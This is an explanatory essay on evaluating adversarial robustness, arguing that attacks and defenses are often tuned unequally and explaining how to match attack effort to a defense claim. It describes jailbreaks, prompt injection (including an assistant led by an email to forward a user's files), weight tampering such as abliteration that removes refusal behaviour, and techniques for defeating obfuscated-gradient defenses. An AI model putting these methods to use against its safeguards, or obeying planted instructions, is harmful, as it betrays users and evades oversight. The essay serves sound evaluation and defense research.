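# Unequal tuning of attacks and defenses in robustness research: how to detect it and how to evaluate fairly

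## What a robustness number measures and how unequal tuning inflates it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. An attack is a procedure that searches for a way to make a model misbehave, and a defense is a change to the model or the software around it that is meant to stop such attacks. A paper that proposes a defense normally tests it against an attack and reports a score. For an image classifier, the score is usually robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. For a language model, it is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted targets on which the attack achieves its goal.

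Either score depends on how good the defense and the attack are, and the same authors usually supply both. They may have spent months adjusting the defense, then taken an existing attack and run it once with the settings its inventors chose for other models. A good score can then come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

### What attackers do

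The standard failure in image classification is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one by shifting the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The classifier recognised a panda in the original but reported a gibbon with high confidence in the altered copy, which looks the same to a person. They explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes little.

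Language models fail in other ways. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets the model to produce something its developer forbade, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as research for a novel. A prompt injection is text, placed in data the model reads, that redirects it from its user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and the assistant forwards her files because one of the emails contains an instruction to do so. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker in a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user.

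A tampering attack changes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations. Anyone who can download the weights can carry out such attacks, and customers of a service that lets them fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can carry out some of them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some tampering needs no training. In abliteration, the attack addressed in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker estimates the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removes it from the weights in a single edit, after which the model largely stops refusing.

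### Threat models

A claim of robustness applies only under a particular threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without it nobody can say which experiment would contradict the claim. A common threat model for images gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, lets them change each pixel by at most ε, and counts any wrong label as a success. Fooling the classifier with larger changes reveals something useful about it but does not refute the claim.

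The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing and may only be able to send queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Some black-box attackers see the model's numerical scores for each possible output, while others see only the final answer. Carlini and his co-authors follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

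The choice of threat model can decide the result. Che and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. One method, representation rerouting, cut its accuracy on a test of that knowledge from 70% to 26%. The best of five attacks that altered only the input raised accuracy to 28%, while the best of six that tampered with the model itself raised it to 66%. The 28% figure could reassure a company that offers the model only through a chat window, but not one that publishes the weights.

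### Attacks as searches

Most attacks in this literature are optimization procedures. The attacker writes down a loss function, whose value rises as the model comes closer to failing, and searches the permitted changes for one that makes the loss large. For images, the standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts at the image or at a random point near it, computes the gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest), and takes a step that way. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The attacker then repeats these steps from the new image. The panda example used a single step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000, enough for the search to converge.

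Text is discrete, so attackers on language models more often propose candidate texts, score the model's responses, keep the better candidates and repeat. A tampering attacker searches over ways to retrain the model, varying the data, learning rate and number of steps. All of these searches have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before the run, and any search can stop early, get stuck or follow a useless signal. One cause of these failures is obfuscated gradients, a property of some defenses that makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model.

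### True and measured robustness

Fix a threat model and let d be a defense. Its true robustness R∗(d) is its accuracy under the strongest attack the threat model allows. Its measured robustness R(d, a) is its accuracy under the attack a that somebody actually ran. In terms of test inputs:

R∗(d) = the share of inputs on which d is right under every permitted alteration

R(d, a) = the share of inputs on which d is right under the one alteration that attack a produced

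If attack a makes defense d fail on an input, then at least one permitted alteration makes d fail on that input, because the alteration a produced is itself permitted. The robust accuracy measured with a is therefore never lower than the true robust accuracy, so R(d, a) ≥ R∗(d) for every attack a. With attack success rate (ASR) the inequality reverses, and the measured rate is never higher than the rate the strongest attacker would reach.

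This holds exactly on a fixed set of inputs, but generalizing the result to other inputs introduces sampling error. With 1,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the measured figure can fall slightly below the true one by chance. The argument also depends on the attack staying within the threat model and on the scoring being correct. For example, an automatic judge that marks harmless answers as harmful can make a defense look worse than it is.

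In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used expected loss instead of accuracy, and called the difference between its true and measured values the model's obscurity to the attacker used. They showed that this gap can be large. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy on the image set CIFAR-10 under an evaluation like the one in the original PixelDefend paper, but less than 10% under a stronger attack. The accuracy of a denoising defense on the larger set ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. For adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training, they could report only that accuracy was below the original 47%.

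The gap varied between defenses, which matters as much as its size. In the earlier figures, PixelDefend beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 28 points. Athalye and colleagues used their own attacks and measured 9% accuracy for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training. Anyone choosing between the two from the published numbers would have picked the wrong one. A better attack could still lower the 47%.

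The inequality makes a successful attack much stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attack inside the threat model brings accuracy down to 10%, true robustness on those inputs is at most 10%, whatever other attacks did. If the attack leaves accuracy at 75%, true robustness could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds that an attack has no fixed strength, because each defense hinders some attacks more than others. An attack's record of breaking earlier defenses is therefore weak evidence that it is well suited to a new one. The most an empirical evaluation can do, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

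An attack's failure can be weak evidence that a defense is robust. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, tested it with an adaptive attack (one designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works) on one combination of benchmark and model. The attack did little better than the original ones, so the paper left it out of the reported stress tests and noted that the observation applied only to that combination. The paper was right not to count this result in the defense's favour, although a table entry would have shown readers what was tried.

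The attack came from *AutoDojo* (2026), which brought attack success back to nontrivial levels against most defenses that had suppressed the static attack, a fixed set of attack inputs chosen without regard to the defense. In a few cases it did worse than the static attack, mainly against defenses that were already weak. An adaptive attack is therefore not always stronger than a static one, and the sensible estimate of R∗(d) is the lowest accuracy under any attack tried. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses the term attack frontier for the worst-case estimate that a set of attacks can produce, and reports that well-chosen subsets of attacks come closer to it as more queries are allowed. The frontier is still an upper bound on true robustness, since it covers only the attacks in the pool.

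### The attack budget and the tuning budget

An attack has two separate budgets. The attack budget is what one run may use, in steps, queries, compute or time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), for example, counts it in arithmetic operations per prompt. The tuning budget is the effort spent choosing the attack's settings and design before the reported run. A defense also has a tuning budget, which includes every version its developers tried and discarded.

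Papers usually state the attack budget, but a large one doesn't mean the attack was tuned. GCG, a widely used attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). An evaluation that runs GCG exactly as published uses all of these queries but has a tuning budget of zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve language-model defenses, evaluations that use optimization attacks at all typically run them as published.

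Extra steps do not make up for a bad setting. A search with the wrong loss function, or with steps so large that it keeps overshooting, can run ten times longer and end no closer to an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. They also say the defaults are suspect because researchers chose them by testing against earlier defenses, and a new defense may differ in a way that makes those settings work poorly.

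Circuit Breakers, a defense that applies representation rerouting to harmful requests, was broken by a modified version of an attack from its own original evaluation. The attack targets the numerical representation of the input. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Schwinn and Geisler made three modifications to it and reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models.

For prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each defense, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The defenses that looked strongest on the static benchmark had low attack success rates there, but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. The comparison does not separate the effect of design from that of extra queries, so it does not show how much of the gap came from tuning.

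A paper can state its tuning budget as plainly as its attack budget. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a search of 40 trials for each tampering attack on each model and kept the trial that produced the most harmful answers, provided that the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. For a fine-tuning attack, the attack budget is one training run and the tuning budget is 40 runs. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can run the same search in private.

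### Picking the best of fifty

How much can selection alone add to a score? The numbers in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

Suppose a team tries fifty configurations of a defense, all with a true robust accuracy of 25%. The team tests each one against a single attack at one fixed setting, which happens to suit some configurations better than others, so the measured accuracies scatter around 45% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The team publishes the highest. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the highest of fifty lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the published figure averages 45 + 2.25 × 6, or about 58.5%. The team has selected the configuration on which this attack setting works worst, without making the defense any more robust.

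Suppose an attacker now tries fifty settings on the chosen defense, and the results vary independently with the same spread as before. Keeping the most damaging setting lowers the figure to 45 − 2.25 × 6, or about 31.5%.

| Settings tried | Defender keeps the highest of them | Attacker keeps the lowest of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 58.5% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 61.5% | 28.5% |

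The published 58.5% overstates true robustness by 33.5 points. The defender's selection accounts for 13.5 of these, which a single rerun with a fresh attack setting would remove on average. Another 13.5 arise because the attacker never searched for a better setting. The last 6.5 remain even after fifty tries, because this family of attacks does not reach the strongest attack. The table also shows that most of the inflation comes early, with ten informal, unrecorded trials already adding more than nine points.

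The calculation assumes that the configurations are equally robust, that the team chooses by measured robustness alone, and that it reports the same measurement it used for choosing. It also assumes that the scatter is normal and independent, both between configurations and between attack settings. A normal curve would occasionally give values below the true 25%, which is impossible here, but that limit is more than three standard deviations below the mean, so it hardly affects fifty draws. If some configurations really are more robust than others, part of the gain from selection is real.

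Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and the result depends on what is correlated. Suppose first that the fifty configurations are variants of one idea, so an attack setting that fails on one tends to fail on the rest. Their scores then differ less, and the defender gains less by picking the best. If the correlation between configurations is 0.5 and each still has a standard deviation of 6, the best of fifty averages about 54.5% instead of 58.5%.

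Suppose instead that the attack settings are similar, so that a defense that resists one tends to resist them all. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen defense keeps half of its 13.5-point advantage against every new setting. The attacker's results then average about 51.8% with a standard deviation of 4.2, and the best of fifty settings lowers measured robustness only to about 42.2%. With a correlation of 1, the sweep doesn't lower the figure at all, and it stays at 58.5% even though true robustness is still 25%. The attacker then needs a different kind of attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn against applying many nearly identical ones. They also recommend scoring each input by the attack that is most effective against it. Counting an input as broken when any of the fifty settings breaks it gives a figure at or below that of the best single setting.

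### The forms that unequal effort takes

The number of settings is the easiest kind of effort to put into a calculation. The two sides of an evaluation can be unequal in at least seven respects:

- Settings tried. The authors compare many learning rates, loss weights and detection thresholds for the defense, then run the attack at its published values.
- Compute. Training the defense may take days while the attack stops after a few minutes. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample compute, on the ground that a defense which falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours gives no security of the kind cryptography offers.
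- Seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Keeping the best of several training runs while starting the attack from one random point is selection of the kind calculated above. In earlier work on abliteration, Brugere and colleagues found papers that varied the seeds of the attack or of the defense, but none that varied both. They crossed three of each.
- Knowledge of the other side. The authors know which attack they will run and may even train against it, while the attack's inventors had never seen the defense. An attacker may also have to work from a substitute model and hope that the results carry over. Uesato and colleagues describe a defense that lost almost no accuracy to such an attack although its true accuracy was 0%.
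- Feedback. The authors see a robustness score after every change they make. The attacker may see a bare refusal, with no indication of whether the last attempt came close.
- Researcher time. A person who asks why an attack failed can often repair it, and that takes hours nobody records. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten defense papers there was one that re-examined existing defenses.
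- The order of moves. In use, the defender commits first and the attacker responds. In many evaluations the attack came first and the authors adjusted the defense until it held. The authors of *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), a detector of unsafe inputs, acknowledge the real order and claim only to detect new inputs from people who have not adapted to the detector. That claim is open to test, but it leaves out any attacker who has read the paper.

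## Deciding how much effort the attacker should be given

Running more attack steps, trying more settings and using more researcher time all cost money, so an evaluator who goes beyond running an attack once at its default settings has to decide where to stop. The three main options are to make as much effort as possible, as much as a realistic attacker would make, or as much as the defender made, and each suits a different claim about the defense.

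### As much as possible

Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker can break a defense at all, regardless of how much effort that takes. They assume that the result against the strongest attacker is the one that matters. Athalye and colleagues say that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. An evaluator with a large budget may find some of those future attacks before others do.

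The background to this view is a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers, including what is now called Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system must remain secure even if an enemy steals it (Petitcolas, 2023). Only the key stays secret, and the users must be able to change it easily. Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system".

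Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". They argued that reviewers can examine a public design without weakening it, that sceptical users can check it before they rely on it, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to support two assumptions, that the attacker knows the design and that the attacker has enough computing power. His second requirement concerns knowledge, so it supports only the assumption that the attacker knows the design. His first requirement concerns effort, but it is weaker than their position, since the system need only be "substantially, if not mathematically, undecipherable". A cipher that takes a month to break could meet that standard if its messages matter for only a few hours.

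A large compute budget therefore needs its own justification, and the best one is that breaking a defense should take far more computation than an attacker could obtain. Nasr and colleagues accept defenses that rely on computational difficulty, provided that breaking them takes more computation than current technology can deliver. A machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key, and no realistic purchase of hardware would make that search feasible. Nasr and colleagues don't count a barrier of one day on a GPU cluster as real security. Such a barrier stops only people who can't rent the cluster.

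This answer gives evaluators no natural stopping point. In practice, "as much as possible" means as much as they can afford, so two teams with different budgets may reach different verdicts on the same defense. The answer also provides little basis for ranking several broken defenses. Nasr and colleagues kept the benchmarks of the original papers and chose for each defense the attack they thought most likely to work, so they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses. A company choosing among the twelve would learn that a determined attacker can get past them, but not which one would take the most effort to break.

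### As much as a realistic attacker would pay

*Risk Under Pressure* argues that evaluations should count the attacker's effort. In its example, two models receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other complies on the tenth attempt. An evaluation that allows ten attempts reports an ASR of 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as much work to break. The paper borrows the idea of a work factor from classical security, meaning the effort needed to breach a system. It argues that defenders should aim to raise that effort until realistic attackers give up, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

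Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the work factor with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Because the password may be adequate against manual guessing but is useless against the computer, a work factor means little unless we compare it with a particular attacker's resources.

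The argument assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of a security mechanism is to raise the attacker's costs. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defenses they reviewed from four leading security conferences, 27% never mentioned cost. They accept that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating such attackers as the main threat to a company choosing which defenses to pay for.

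*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar case about what attackers would bother to do. It discusses the common example of someone making tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This attack takes expertise and may fail on the real car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. The paper also notes that companies knowingly use imperfect malware classifiers in places where attackers have little financial reason to evade them.

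Making an evaluation realistic can also mean giving the attacker more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally and crop or re-film the picture to get past automated copyright checks. Because their viewers don't mind obvious changes, an evaluation that limits the attacker to invisible ones would overstate the defense's robustness, however many attack steps it allows.

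Some evidence suggests that real attackers differ from researchers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in one month. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades. These pages show what attackers do while simple tricks still work, but they are weaker evidence of what attackers would do after a defender had blocked those tricks.

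The main difficulty with this answer is that the cost of breaking a defense is as hard to measure as its robustness, and for the same reason. A working attack gives only an upper limit on the lowest cost of breaking the defense, since someone else may find a lower-cost attack. If no attack works, the evaluator has no upper limit and no reliable lower limit either. *Risk Under Pressure* records the cost of reaching a 50% success rate as infinite when an attack doesn't get there within ten steps. Its version of GCG tries 128 candidates per step, so a full run tests about one two-hundredth as many candidates as GCG's published settings allow. An infinite cost therefore means only that the attack failed in this short run.

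Saltzer and Schroeder observed that attackers often get in by finding a mistake in a system, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. Even after an attack, it is hard to put a price on the time skilled people spent on it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Which attack was cheaper depends on the price of a query and of an hour's work.

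A further problem is that attackers can share their work. Suppose it costs I to develop an attack and E to use it each time. If the attack gets n uses, the average cost of a use is

c(n) = I/n + E

If an attack costs $20,000 to develop and $5 per use (invented figures), using it once costs $20,005, but using it 10,000 times averages $7 per use. The high development cost deters only an attacker who must pay all of it. For open-weight models, the cost of reuse can be close to zero, because one person can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for others to download.

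Smartcard evaluators already score these two kinds of effort separately. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives one score for creating an attack and another for repeating it on a second card with a script from the first attacker. More than a month spent creating the attack normally earns 5 points, and more than a month spent repeating it earns 8. Evaluators add both scores to the points for expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the card. On the scale shown by the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026), a card gets no rating if the total is 15 or less, while 31 or more means that it resists attackers with high potential.

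### As much as the defender spent

The third answer is to give the attack and the defense the same tuning budget. If the defense's developers tried fifty configurations, the evaluator tries fifty settings of the attack. The premise is that a score should reflect the method and not the amount of work spent tuning it.

This answer works best for comparisons. In the invented example of the fifty configurations, a search over fifty attack settings still left measured accuracy 6.5 points too high. That error matters when measuring how robust one defense is, but if a rival defense tested the same way has the same error, the difference between their scores is still correct. The errors may differ, though, because an attack may suit one defense better than the other.

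The rule needs a unit of effort, such as trials or compute. Suppose one trial of the defense takes two days of training and one trial of the attack takes ten minutes. If the defense gets fifty trials, matching the number of trials gives the attacker fifty, while matching compute gives the attacker 14,400. Trials are the better unit when one side may have had more chances to pick a lucky result, and compute is better when the attack may have stopped too early.

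The rule can also mislead when two defenses had different tuning budgets. If one defense was tuned over fifty configurations and the other over five, giving each attacker the same budget as its defender would test the first defense harder. The two defenses need equal tuning budgets before their scores can be compared fairly.

Real attackers don't have to stop at the defender's budget. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Few Steps Further*, using the case of open-weight models, whose developers sometimes add a defense meant to survive harmful fine-tuning. A developer could respond to longer attacks by training the defense for longer, but has to commit to a defense before releasing the weights. The attacker can then examine the weights and choose a larger training budget. The defense must therefore hold at budgets beyond those used to build and test it. In the paper's experiments,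 all 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release. Zloczower and colleagues note that their longest attack was also finite, so a defense that withstood it might still fail against a longer one.

The argument is strongest for released weights, because the developer can't recall them. The operator of a spam filter or a hosted chatbot can respond to new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first in any threat model and whether the game repeats, and they note that a defender who moves second has a large advantage. In a repeated contest, the two sides' continuing budgets can help an evaluator estimate how long each attack will stay useful, but they don't limit what the next attacker may spend.

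### Matching the effort to the claim

The three answers conflict less once the claim is clear. The table gives an invented example of each kind of claim.

| Claim | Example | Effort for the attacker | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot be broken" | No fine-tuning can restore an open-weight model's knowledge of hazardous biology and leave the model useful. | No fixed limit: several kinds of attack, each tuned, with larger budgets until more effort stops helping | One successful attack within the threat model |
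| "Costs at least X to break" | Each harmful answer from a chat service costs the attacker at least $1,000. | A wide search for the cheapest attack, in which any single attack may cost up to X | One working attack that costs less than X |
| "Better than method B" | A new training method makes image classifiers more robust than adversarial training does. | Equal tuning budgets for the two defenses, and the same search for attacks on each | A matched evaluation in which B does at least as well |

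No experiment can establish the first claim, which would need a proof covering every permitted attack. Researchers whose attacks all failed can report what they tried and how much effort they used. They can't conclude that breaking the defense takes at least that much effort, because a different attack might have succeeded with less.

For the same reason, the limit X in the second claim applies to each attack and not to the whole evaluation. The claim is that no attack requiring less effort than X exists, and a team that uses only X in total may have tested just one way of using it. Smartcard evaluation offers a practical compromise. According to ENISA's guidance, evaluators are unlikely to attack a card for more than three months, but they estimate how long the shortest complete attack would take. They may extrapolate to more than four months only from well-understood measurements, and the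 developer can challenge the calculation.

The right value of X depends on how people use the system. ENISA's guidance compares two cards. One holds only its owner's keys, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The other holds keys shared by the whole system, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. An evaluator of a language model similarly has to consider whether the secret, account or harmful answer will still be valuable when the attack finishes.

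Claims of the third kind need effort that is both equal and large enough. A weak attack applied equally to two defenses can make the weaker defense look stronger, as happened with PixelDefend and adversarial training. The attacker should also have the same opportunity to tune against each defense, which usually leads to different final settings, because a single shared setting may work better against one defense than the other.

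Problems arise when researchers claim something other than what they tested. If a matched comparison shows that a defense beats its rivals at fifty trials each, that result doesn't justify calling the defense robust in general or telling a company that an attack would be too expensive.

### When only the attack is tuned

Researchers who propose an attack can make the opposite mistake. They may spend months tuning the attack and then run the defense at its default settings, perhaps on a model those settings were not chosen for. This can make the defense look worse than it is.

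Suppose a jailbreak detector blocks requests that score above a threshold. In a hypothetical test on a new model, the strongest attack succeeds 90% of the time at the default threshold, but only 40% of the time at the best threshold that still lets ordinary requests through. A paper that reports 90% is correct about the default version, but it would be wrong to conclude that the method can do no better.

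Such a paper can establish an upper limit on the robustness of the defense at its default settings, d₀, but no limit on the robustness of the method. Let M be the highest true robustness that any usable settings achieve. Then R∗(d₀) ≤ M, because the default is one of the available settings. By the inequality from the first section, R(d₀, a) ≥ R∗(d₀), because attack a may not be the strongest. The measured figure R(d₀, a) can therefore be above or below M.

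Whether an attacker should also tune the defense depends on the claim being tested. If a developer releases a particular model and calls it secure, an attacker who breaks that model has refuted the claim and doesn't need to tune anything on the developer's behalf. But researchers who conclude from an attack that a whole type of defense doesn't work should first make a reasonable effort to tune that defense.

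Researchers should tune the defense before they run the final attack. If they keep adjusting it until it stops that attack, they repeat the original mistake, because the attacker has had no chance to respond. Zloczower and colleagues used validation data to choose settings for four of their six defenses, balancing low harmfulness against general ability, and kept those settings fixed during the attack. For the other two, they used the final version from training. They also attacked an undefended copy of each model in the same way to show how much protection the defense added.

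That reference is especially useful when researchers move a defense to a new task. One of the six defenses was designed to make models forget hazardous biology, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests in general. On one of the four models, Zephyr-7B-β, the adapted version was already more harmful than the other defended models before the attack began. A high score after the attack is then poor evidence about how well the original method resists fine-tuning.

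Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) observes that each new attack on image classifiers beats its predecessors under a different experimental setup, with different hyperparameters and numbers of calls to the model. Researchers who propose a new attack have much more reason to tune it than to tune the older ones. An evaluator who picks an attack because it won such a comparison may be picking the one that received the most tuning.

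Apruzzese and colleagues also ask researchers who propose attacks to consider simple countermeasures, since nobody will launch an attack that a basic rule can stop. Researchers can test this by adding an obvious filter and reporting the result. They should then let the attacker adapt to the filter, knowing as much about it as about the rest of the defense.

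## Checking that the attack can optimize at all

Extra effort helps an attacker only if the search can make progress against the defense. Before scaling up an attack, an evaluator therefore needs evidence that it can find adversarial examples for this particular defense if they exist. Researchers developed most of the tests for this for image classifiers between 2018 and 2022. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on them, and sometimes draw stronger conclusions from a passed test than it supports.

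### Projected gradient descent step by step

The first section described projected gradient descent in outline. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train classifiers and to test them, and their version became the usual starting point for attacks that may change each pixel by at most ε. Each step follows the rule

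xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel moves up or down by α, or stays still if its gradient is zero. Π projects the result back into the permitted region.

The attacker has to choose a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss. The step size and number of steps limit how far the search can move each pixel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel by up to 0.4. Twenty steps of that size would cover only 0.2, so a search starting from the original image could never reach the edge of the permitted region. If the steps are very large,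 pixels jump from one edge to the other and the search skips the values in between.

Restarts repeat the search from different random points near the image, and the attacker keeps the most damaging result. On one adversarially trained MNIST classifier, accuracy was 93.2% under an attack with 40 steps and one start. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

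The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It can fail on a very confident classifier because the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two classifiers trained on voting data and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. An attacker can often avoid this with a loss computed from the logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities.

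### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Rounding is one source of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues sorted them into three kinds and gave a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel normally leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense when computing the classifier's output, but substitutes a smooth function for the awkward operation when computing the gradient. Many defenses clean up the image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x. The attacker can then treat the derivative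 of g as 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all, because the attack is then optimized against a different model.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image, such as resizing it by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be misleading for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, then

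∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attacker can draw k transformations, compute a gradient for each and step in the average direction. The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging 25 gradients cuts it to a fifth, but each step then costs 25 times as much.

Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimization loop that repairs the image before classification. The gradient can grow or shrink at every step until it is unusable. The remedy is reparameterization, in which the attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the repair loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z instead of pixels. The gradient of the classifier's output f(h(z)) then no longer passes through the loop.

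To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict their claims.

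| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Claimed accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend with a normally trained classifier | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of those choices was enough for the attack to work. For thermometer encoding, the measured accuracy of 30% was worse than the 47% that adversarial training reached without any encoding. Its developers had trained the classifier against their own weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

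The remedies do not always match the categories neatly. For example, the attack on PixelDefend used BPDA. Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, replaces an image with a similar one from an image generator. Searching over the generator's inputs produced adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect version of the defense, but the real version replaced images imprecisely, which disrupted the adversarial examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

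### When the settings decide the result

An attack can also fail on a defense whose gradients are correct. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial copy, and claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, with the attacker aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label, the claimed accuracy was 27.9%, against 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the developers' own evaluation code and found that raising the attack from its default 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With their own standard version of the attack and up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The training had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

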